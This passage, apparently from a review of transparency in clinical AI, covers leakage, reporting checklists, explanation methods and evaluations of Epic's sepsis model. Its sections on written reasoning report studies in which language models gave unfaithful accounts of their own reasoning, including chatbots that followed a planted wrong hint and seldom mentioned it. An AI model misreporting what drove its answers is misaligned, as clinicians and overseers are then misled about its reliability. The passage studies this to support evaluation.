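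Leakage is especially difficult to handle in clinical notes. A doctor may write "home tomorrow" before anyone enters a discharge order, and *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that filtering notes by time does not reliably remove such cues. Whether this counts as leakage is debatable, since the note exists when the model makes its prediction, but a prediction that only repeats what the doctor has just written is of little use to the ward.

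Test data can also influence development through leakage. Suppose the company fills in missing lactate values with the average for all patients, including those it has set aside for testing. The finished model contains just the average, so only a record of the calculation would show whose results went into it.

Other leaks leave signs that an outsider can notice. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) lists implausibly high performance from one or a few inputs, and a collapse in performance when developers train on earlier patients and test on later ones. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) proposes using explanation methods to look for suspicious cues in notes before training. A silent trial on current patients can also reveal the damage, because the software has no access to future information. So it is possible to discover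 leakage without a record of the steps, but hard to trace its cause, or to rule it out when the results are good but not suspiciously so.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for researchers who publish a prediction model or an evaluation of one. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out the checklist's 27 main items, which cover most of the choices described above. They apply to simple formulas as well as machine learning.

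| Choice | What the checklist asks researchers to report |
|---|---|
| Question | The target population, the intended purpose and users, and any known health inequalities |
| Label | Its definition, how and when they assessed it, why they chose it, and whether they assessed it consistently across social groups |
| Exclusions | The rules for including patients, and the reasons for leaving out any data |
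| Annotators | Their qualifications and demographic characteristics, if the label requires subjective judgment |
| Missing data | How they handled the gaps |
| Model selection | The type of model, the reasons for it, and all the steps in building it, including the tuning of settings |
| Threshold | How they identified it, and why |
| Updates | Any changes that followed an evaluation, and how the updated model performed |

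The checklist does not specifically mention disagreements between annotators. Its item on labels might not have exposed the cost program's bias either, because the manufacturer could have truthfully reported that it measured spending the same way for everyone. The item on health inequalities would have been more likely to draw attention to the problem.

Researchers also have to say where readers can find the study protocol, or that they did not prepare one. If they deposited a protocol before the test, readers can see whether the label or the threshold changed after the first results came in. Outsiders can check few other parts of a development history without the developer's files.

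Collins and colleagues emphasize that the checklist does not measure quality. Researchers could fully disclose that they used the test patients' data to pick the best of 20 models, and their results would still be unreliable.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool for judging quality, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover the patients and data, the inputs, the label and the analysis. According to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, which used the tool, reviewers consider whether each input will be available when staff use the model and whether there is a risk of leakage. Unfavorable answers about the evaluation indicate a high risk of bias, which here means systematic error in the reported performance, not unfairness to a group.

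Reviewers can also answer "no information", as *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* explains, and this answer can outnumber the others. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models that predict a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used an older version of the tool. Many of the studies it covered did not report their thresholds or safeguards against leakage, so a full PROBAST+AI assessment would mostly have recorded missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

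### Plans for future changes

A predetermined change control plan describes changes that a company intends to make, while these tools deal with work that researchers have already done. In the United States, a company can submit a plan when it asks the FDA to authorize a device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again each time.

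The sepsis company's plan might allow it to retrain the model once a year on newer records if sensitivity stays above 60 percent overall and falls by no more than two percentage points in any ethnic group. The plan would not cover extending the alert to children. A regulator should also ask whether the company can tell if it has met these limits, because in a group with 20 cases of sepsis, one more missed case lowers sensitivity by five percentage points.

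A plan shows what may change and under which rules, but not which changes the company has made or whether the new version passed its tests. Hospitals also need a log that gives the date, reason and test results for every update.

### Buijsman's objection to process transparency

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman argued in 2024 that people cannot establish what a finished system is like from knowing how developers built it, because the behavior of machine learning systems is hard to predict from the steps that produced them. Developers may have taken sensible precautions that did not work. Buijsman was considering what the public needs to know to judge whether an organization can legitimately use an algorithm.

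Buijsman's main example is the entry in Amsterdam's public algorithm register for a model that estimated the risk of illegal holiday rentals. The entry described efforts to keep the model from fitting old cases too closely, a method for explaining its scores and further research into bias. It did not report how well any of these measures worked. Buijsman observes that the text about performance would fit a model with 60 percent accuracy as well as one with 99 percent.

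This objection is convincing only against process disclosure that omits results. Buijsman also criticizes accounts that report only accuracy and fairness, because they omit human oversight and people's chances to contest a decision. Buijsman's proposal includes much information about the process, since developers would state which values they considered, how they defined and measured them, how well the system met those measures, and how they resolved conflicts between values.

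Readers also need process records to judge whether results are credible. Suppose two companies each report an AUC of 0.90 for a sepsis alert. One tested its final model once, on new patients. The other tried 20 versions on its test patients, reported the best, and included antibiotics given after sepsis began as an input. Only the first company's figure is good evidence of how its alert will perform. A hospital that runs its own silent trial depends less on the company's development history. But if the hospital uses the company's label, its trial can repeat the label's flaws, just as the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied looked fair when they measured it against cost.

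Another reply is that people care about fair procedure as well as results. Buijsman accepts this and cites research in which people were more satisfied with a decision when they thought the procedure was fair, even if the decision went against them. They wanted a chance to be heard and evidence that the decision makers had considered their needs.

Describing a procedure may not meet those wishes. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman cites, explaining step by step how an algorithm divided goods among participants did not make it seem fairer to them. Letting groups discuss and change the division did, although 80 percent of them left it as it was. Buijsman acknowledges that these participants may have realized the division was already the best available. Even so, the experiment suggests that patients would benefit more from having a say in how developers build a tool than from reading about it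 afterward.

TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to report any involvement of patients and the public, or to state that there was none. Martens, Bakunda and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Inclusion for Participatory Design*, consider this requirement too general because it can leave out caregivers and community advisory boards. They recommend including patients in the study team when researchers define the label, and describe a project in which a patient noticed something the researchers had missed, that a model's accuracy could depend on whether people took their prescribed medication. Such involvement gives patients a voice and can improve the tool, but it does not replace measurement. A patient panel could have agreed in good faith that spending was a sensible measure of need, and the bias would have remained until someone compared the scores with patients' health.

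## Outcome transparency: how an output was produced

A nurse who wants to know why the sepsis alert flagged a particular patient needs an explanation of that one output, because even the alert's full development history may not show the reason. Developers offer these explanations in several forms: a list of how much each input contributed, a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the output, a heat map laid over an image and, for language models, written reasoning or cited sources.

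An explanation is faithful if it names what determined the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Readers tend to judge plausibility by comparing the explanation with what they know about medicine, which does not show what happened inside the model. Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020), in *Black Box Medicine and Transparency*, point out that an explanation of any kind can be good as an explanation even if its premises are false.

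### Contributions of each input

Each contribution is measured against a comparison group. Suppose a hospital uses the invented sepsis formula. Its patients have an average age of 60, 20 percent have high lactate and 30 percent have a high heart rate. Entering these averages in the formula (−5 + 0.04 × age + 1.2 for high lactate + 0.8 for a high heart rate) gives log-odds of −5 + 2.4 + 0.24 + 0.24 = −2.12. For the 70-year-old with high lactate and a high heart rate, the log-odds are −0.2. The contribution of each factor is its coefficient in the formula multiplied by the difference between this patient's value and the average.

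| Input | This patient | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 60 | 0.04 × 10 | +0.40 |
| High lactate | 1 (yes) | 0.2 | 1.2 × 0.8 | +0.96 |
| High heart rate | 1 (yes) | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.7 | +0.56 |

The contributions add up to 1.92, the difference between −2.12 and −0.2. They raise the patient's predicted risk from 11 percent to 45 percent, and lactate accounts for half of the rise in log-odds.

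The explanation depends on the comparison group. If the patient were compared with those in an intensive care unit where the average age is 70 and 80 percent have high lactate, age would contribute nothing and lactate only 0.24, even though the patient, the formula and the score would be the same. A nurse who is shown a list of "main factors" therefore also needs to know the comparison group.

Missing values cause another problem. The formula treats an unmeasured lactate as normal, so lactate's contribution is 1.2 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.24. The display would list lactate among the factors that lowered the risk, even though nobody had measured it. This explanation would accurately describe the model's calculation but mislead the nurse about the patient.

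The arithmetic is harder for a model made of decision trees, because the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose a model adds 1.0 to the log-odds only if lactate and heart rate are both high, and we compare a patient with both to a patient with neither. If lactate is changed first, it adds nothing, and changing heart rate then adds the full 1.0. In the opposite order, lactate adds the full 1.0. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages over every possible order and gives each input 0.5. With 66 inputs, the number of orders has 93 digits, so programs use shortcuts. The best-known method for estimating these values is SHAP.

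Another popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, collects the model's score for each and fits a simple formula to the results. That formula describes the model only for patients similar to this one. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithful or Just Plausible* that SHAP and LIME identify influential inputs but do not reveal the associations a model has learned. In the pneumonia project, for example, either method could have shown that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, but not why.

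### What would have to differ

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different output. Suppose the sepsis alert fires at a predicted risk of 25 percent or higher. If the 70-year-old's lactate had been normal, the risk would have been 20 percent and the alert would not have fired. If only the heart rate had been normal, the risk would have been 27 percent and the alert would still have fired. With both values high, the alert would not have fired only if the patient had been 47 or younger.

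All three statements are true, but the one about lactate is the most useful because the nurse can ask for a repeat test. A program that searches only for the smallest change may report that a younger patient would have had a different output, so developers have to specify which changes are worth reporting. Staff also have to remember that the statement describes what would change the model's output, not what would treat the infection.

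To explain how a model classified a scan, a program can generate an altered version that the model would classify differently. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 118 people saw either altered images or one of two other kinds of explanation. The altered images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is an improvement only if the tool is reliable.

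### Heat maps and the randomization test

A heat map colors the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the output. The simplest method calculates the gradient, which is how much the output score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. GradCAM works on larger regions. It takes the last layer of the network that still retains information about position, calculates how strongly each pattern in that layer affects the score, and colors the regions where the influential patterns appear. Guided Backpropagation traces the gradient back through the network, setting negative values to zero at each step. Its maps tend to have crisp outlines, which makes them look convincing.

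Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the model. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a method that combines it with GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

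With some other methods, the positive and negative values in the maps became scrambled almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph after several layers of randomization. People who judge these methods by eye could easily miss the failure.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorize shuffled labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. They argue that a map cannot explain how CT scans relate to diagnoses if assigning the diagnoses at random leaves it unchanged.

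*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticizes the test, arguing that the choice of task can distort the result. Its version uses images containing several objects, only one of which determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation passes. The number of objects matters because almost any map of a single-object picture will outline that object. The paper keeps the basic principle that nobody should use a map that is independent of the model it is supposed to explain.

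*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that, on chest X-rays, GradCAM was the most sensitive to randomized weights and labels. Passing this randomization test is a minimum requirement because it shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right places, so researchers also use other tests. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) also compares maps with known locations of disease and with maps from separately trained networks.

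A poor match between a map and the known disease locations can result from a flaw in the model rather than in the map. If a model relies on a shortcut, such as the lettering on the film, a faithful map will highlight the lettering and overlap little with the diseased area.

### Written reasoning and cited sources

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, either because they are prompted to or because of how they were trained. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and many researchers treat it as one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain of thought. Of the 35 on medicine, 14 based their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that the text reflects the model's internal computation.

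Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation. For example, a tool might read the nursing notes and write: "The patient had shaking chills overnight. The heart rate is rising. Infection is likely."

- Each step must matter. If the tool would reach the same conclusion after someone replaced "had shaking chills" with "had no chills", that step is decoration.
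- The conclusion must depend on the steps. It doesn't if the tool settled on infection because an earlier doctor had written "?sepsis", and then looked for reasons.
- The text must mention every factor that was important to the conclusion.
- The reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field.

The last condition fits awkwardly with the others, because an accurate report of bad reasoning would still be faithful. Barez and colleagues partly concede this. They also do not expect the text to cover every internal calculation, as long as it correctly summarizes the ones that mattered.

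A model's explanation can fail the third condition even for a simple sum. Researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues suggest that such mismatches arise because a network performs many calculations at once, while a written account presents them one step at a time.

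Some tools cite sources for their answers. The software searches a collection of guidelines or the patient's own notes and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, and the model writes an answer that cites them. A clinician can open a cited document to check that it exists and supports the statement. *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology* lists fabricated references among the risks of language models, so it is worth checking that a source exists. Reading the source can't show whether it influenced the answer, which is a question of faithfulness, but this often doesn't matter at the bedside. If a cited note from 2 a.m. records shaking chills, the doctor has a reason to examine the patient whether or not the note influenced the answer.

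*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro et al., 2026) reports on workshops in Geneva with hospital staff, patients, caregivers and students. Participants asked, unprompted, about the origin of a tool's sources more often than about most other things. The paper also cites evidence that explanations reduce blind acceptance when they make checking easy. A clinician can check a quotation with a time stamp in seconds, but checking a page of fluent reasoning may take longer than working out the diagnosis from scratch.

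### Does stated medical reasoning match what drove the answer?

Afolabi and colleagues tested three 2025 chatbots, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each chatbot gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each step. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time.

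Afolabi and colleagues take this as likely evidence that the chatbots often rationalized their answers afterward. They add that blanking out text helped more often than it harmed, but this compares rates calculated from very different numbers of questions. For ChatGPT, the harm rate is based on the 92 questions it first answered correctly, and the help rate on the 8 it got wrong. Across all questions, every chatbot's accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

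Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models with 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed these from the question one by one. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o mini kept its answer when they removed the facial abnormalities it had cited, but changed it when they removed the heart defect. Overall, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3 percent of the time. The rate was 21 percent when the original answer was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is trustworthy.

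That conclusion is reasonable, but the test probably underestimates how often the cited concepts matter. The sepsis alert would still have fired without the 70-year-old's high heart rate, so Bolla and colleagues' measure would classify heart rate as unused, even though it raised the score. In a textbook case, several findings point to the same diagnosis, so a doctor reasoning honestly would also keep the diagnosis without one of them.

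Wrong answers may come more often from cases in which the model was uncertain, where almost any edit can change its answer. The results fit this interpretation, since a model's explanations appeared more faithful the less consistently it answered when asked the same question ten times. A better test would measure how much each removal changes the probability of the answer, even when the answer stays the same.

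Experiments with hints give stronger evidence that a chatbot's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The chatbots chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but followed it just as readily. In a hospital, a mistaken diagnosis in an earlier doctor's note might act as the same kind of hint. The tool could repeat the mistake and support it with medical reasons, and the next doctor would think that two independent judgments agreed.

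*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) defends written reasoning against hint experiments. It finds that the reasoning can affect the answer even when it never mentions the hint. This is a fair objection to calling the whole text unfaithful, but the reader still does not learn about the hint, which was the factor that mattered most.

Not every trick works on every model. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a model's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points when the correct option always appeared in the same position in the examples it saw. Afolabi and colleagues tried a similar trick on the 2025 chatbots and found very little effect. Newer models may also resist hints better, so developers would have to repeat the tests for each version. The tests would also need to be more realistic. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large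 language models* (2026) notes that Afolabi and colleagues' removal test covers only multiple-choice questions and recommends extending it to the free-text lists of possible diagnoses that doctors use.

### Automation bias and the Jabbour experiment

Explanations are supposed to help clinicians notice when a tool is wrong, but they have to overcome automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly.

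*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from being misled by a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. After two cases without AI, each participant saw six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

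| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy from the 73.0 percent baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by about two points less when heat maps were shown, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

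The bias was visible in these heat maps. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) reports that one of the biased models rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and that its maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians saw this evidence, but their accuracy still suffered. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Even a faithful explanation is therefore not enough if the clinician does not recognize that the model's reason is a bad one.

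Heat maps may also add little when a model is good. In another study covered by the review of medical imaging methods, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy unaided, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent with heat maps added. The increase from adding heat maps was not significant.

### Trials with language models

Written explanations have done better in at least one trial. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group that saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw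 only a diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists recognize GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses and followed wrong advice most of the time. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted wrong diagnoses 30.4 percent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 percent for those who saw only a diagnosis. The difference was clearer for correct diagnoses, which radiologists accepted 91 to 94 percent of the time with reasoning and 81 to 90 percent without it. They accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was right (90.8 percent) as when it was wrong (94.0 percent).

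The reasoning therefore seems to have worked mainly by persuasion. Persuasion raises accuracy when the tool is usually right, and GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of these cases when it wrote out its reasoning. It was right in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. This difference may explain part of the gap between the groups, but the reasoning still had an advantage after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for it.

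Persuasive output is dangerous when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, but for some physicians the researchers had inserted serious errors into its suggestions. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, despite their training. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language model suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but that biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit and adding written reasoning did not restore it.

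### The argument against explanations for single patients

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made the best-known case against relying on such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). A heat map that highlights the lower part of the right lung shows where the model responded, but not whether it responded to, say, a cloudy patch of pneumonia or a tube lying across the lung. A radiologist who sees pneumonia there will probably assume that the model detected it too. As Afolabi and colleagues recount the argument, this creates an illusion that the model reasons as people do, which leads to misplaced trust.

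Rudin objects that post hoc explanations are sometimes wrong. A clinician cannot tell from an explanation whether it is wrong for a particular patient. Ghassemi and co-authors conclude that current explanation methods cannot justify confidence in a single output, and that thorough testing of the model is a better basis for trust. Weiner and colleagues also warn that explanations of AI outputs are often inaccurate or misleading because they are typically post hoc, but they still call for outcome transparency.

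The argument is strongest for opaque models. It is much weaker for a readable model such as the sepsis formula, because the contributions calculated from the formula are exact and anyone can check them by hand. It is also weaker for quotations from a patient's notes, because the clinician can evaluate the evidence without trusting the tool's explanation of its output. For heat maps and unsupported written reasoning, the experiments since 2021 have mostly strengthened the argument.

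Explanations are also useful for finding faults in a model, which is the most important of their other uses and one that Ghassemi and co-authors accept. A developer can look at thousands of explanations together. If 600 out of 1,000 heat maps highlight the letter in the corner of the X-ray, there is good reason to suspect a shortcut, even if some of the maps are wrong. The developer can then test this by swapping the letters between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Faithfulness is still essential, because a map that would look the same for a network with random weights cannot help debug the real one.

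Written reasoning can help in a similar way, and Barez and colleagues recommend keeping it for communication and monitoring. A doctor can spot an error if the text mentions a drug that the patient never took, but learns little from error-free text about how the tool reached its answer.

Explanations can also help people contest a decision, whatever rights the law gives them. A nurse who sees a mistyped blood pressure in the explanation of an alert can correct it. A patient whose score was too low to qualify for a program offering extra help could object more effectively after learning that the score reflected past spending. An unfaithful explanation could be worse than none, because the patient might spend months disputing a reason that had no part in the decision.

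The remaining use is informing patients. Ordish and colleagues argue that what makes an explanation good depends on what someone wants explained and why. A patient who asks about an unexpected blood test may need only to hear that a high lactate result set off a warning and that the doctor wants to rule out an infection. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that when people without medical training and an AI tool were both wrong about a radiology report, seeing the tool's explanation moved people toward the correct answer.

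Patients may still struggle to tell good explanations from bad ones. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three chatbots' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and completeness, but the laypeople rated all three about equally trustworthy and easy to understand. The groups were small, and most of the laypeople were young women in Europe. Even so, the result supports having a clinician check an AI tool's explanation before a patient relies on it.

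## Performance results and whether they make explanation unnecessary

Suppose the invented sepsis company supplies everything the four definitions require. It describes the records from its 12 hospitals, publishes its formula, releases the history of its development and shows the nurse an exact list of contributions with every alert. A hospital could read all of this without learning how many cases of sepsis the system misses or how many of its alerts are false.

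Only performance results can fill this gap. Some philosophers go further and argue that good enough results would let a hospital do without explanations. Whether they are right depends on what the results contain and how well they hold up elsewhere.

### What performance results should contain

A single figure, such as an AUC of 0.86, leaves out most of what a hospital needs to know about a tool, including its accuracy in different groups of patients, its calibration, the setting in which it was tested and its effects on care.

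Tuttle and colleagues' results for Epic's current model show why performance should be examined by patient group. The AUC was 0.86 for all stays but 0.75 among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. At the threshold of 25, the model flagged about a third of these older patients who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it flagged fewer than 1 percent of those without sepsis but caught only 35 percent of the cases. Sensitivity was 63 percent for White patients and 60 percent for Black patients, but only 77 of the cases were in Black patients, so the Wilson interval for their sensitivity runs from 49 to 70 percent.

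Calibration is the match between predicted risks and how often the disease occurs. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 30 percent, about 60 of them should turn out to have the disease. The AUC does not detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If the company took a well-calibrated model and halved every predicted risk, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUC would not change. But a hospital that meant to alert at a risk of 10 percent would alert only at a true risk of 20 percent, and would miss the patients whose true risk was between 10 and 20 percent.

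Epic's score is not a percentage, so Dutta and colleagues checked its calibration by rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 and comparing it with the share of patients who had sepsis. The calibration error, under the definition common in research, is roughly the average gap between the two. It was 0.05, which is larger than the overall sepsis rate of 0.029, or 2.9 percent of encounters.

A description of the test setting should cover the hospitals, the dates, whether staff could see the tool's output, and what counted as a success. An alert on Monday for sepsis that begins on Thursday might count as a correct prediction in one study and a false alarm in another.

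Effects on care include earlier treatment and higher survival. An accurate alert may achieve neither if it mostly flags patients whom doctors are already treating. Researchers measure these effects much less often than accuracy. In the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of 11 studies measured them.

### Model cards and the Model Facts label

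In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard form for such information, the model card. It describes a finished model, whereas a datasheet describes a dataset. A model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (such as groups of people or conditions that might affect performance), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The quantitative analyses break the results down by the groups listed under factors. A card should also define what the model predicts. For example, one of the original cards, for a model that detects toxic comments online, defines "toxic".

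The Model Facts label, which Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University proposed in 2020, adapts the model card for clinicians. It is a one-page summary, like a medicine label, of what the model predicts, for which patients, how well it did in tests, how to use it and when not to. A hospital's data scientists might want the whole model card, but a nurse is more likely to need the warning that nobody has tested the model on children.

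Developers can choose what to disclose in both documents. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan researcher who helped test Epic's first sepsis model, raised this problem in Contagion's article *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*. He said it is hard to know how much to trust a model's confidential information sheet without independent evaluation, because the developer alone decides what to measure and report.

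### Why results do not travel

Even accurately reported results can mislead a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test. Suppose an alert has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 20% have the disease | Hospital where 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 160 | 16 |
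| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% | 16 ÷ 114 = 14% |

The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A vendor that tested the alert at the first hospital could truthfully advertise that two in three alerts were correct. At the second hospital, only one in seven would be correct, even though the software was the same and was just as accurate there for both sick and healthy patients.

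A hospital cannot reliably predict its results by putting its own prevalence into the formula, because sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals. In Oregon, Wong and colleagues found sepsis in 6.4 percent of the encounters they analyzed, and at a sensitivity of 60 percent the specificity of Epic's current model was 88 percent. At MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that treats many poor and uninsured patients, sepsis occurred in 1.8 percent of encounters. Using Oregon's specificity, the formula predicts that about 8 percent of MetroHealth's alerts would be right. The actual figure was 20 percent, because specificity there was 96 percent. The prediction was too low for MetroHealth and could just as easily be too high for another hospital.

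### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a form of logistic regression it had developed on pooled data from three health care organizations. By 2021, 170 of Epic's customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's internal documents and results it had reported with researchers at other health systems gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

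In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. (Andrew Wong also led the 2026 study of the current version.) They examined 38,455 past hospital stays of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

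Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 percent, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested, the model generated alerts in 6,971 stays, nearly one in five. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the stays with alerts involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 cases that the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. These patients, whom an alert was most likely to help, made up 7 percent of all those with sepsis.

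Epic replied that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning that should come before real use, and that their threshold was low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but it would also have raised the share of missed cases above 67 percent. It would not have changed the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

Epic also denied that the model was secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the full formula and the inputs, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website. Customers therefore had considerable algorithmic transparency, some process transparency and Epic's performance results, but the model did much worse in Michigan than those results suggested.

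In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh traces the difference to the label, explaining that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had measured different things. A hospital that knew about the label could have suspected a problem, but it would have needed its own test to measure its size.

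A later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), shows how much the result depends on which scores the evaluation includes. The study analyzed 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis. In most of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

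| Scores that Kamran and colleagues counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before clinicians placed any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On the strictest test, the model's alerts were right about as often as picking patients at random would have been. The model had less data early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop. But its inputs included antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill probably came from data showing that doctors had already started treatment.

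The first version also did badly in two Houston emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to them from 2023. The model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases when only alerts in the six hours before sepsis counted, and 41.5 percent when alerts at any time during the hospital encounter counted. The median warning time was zero minutes.

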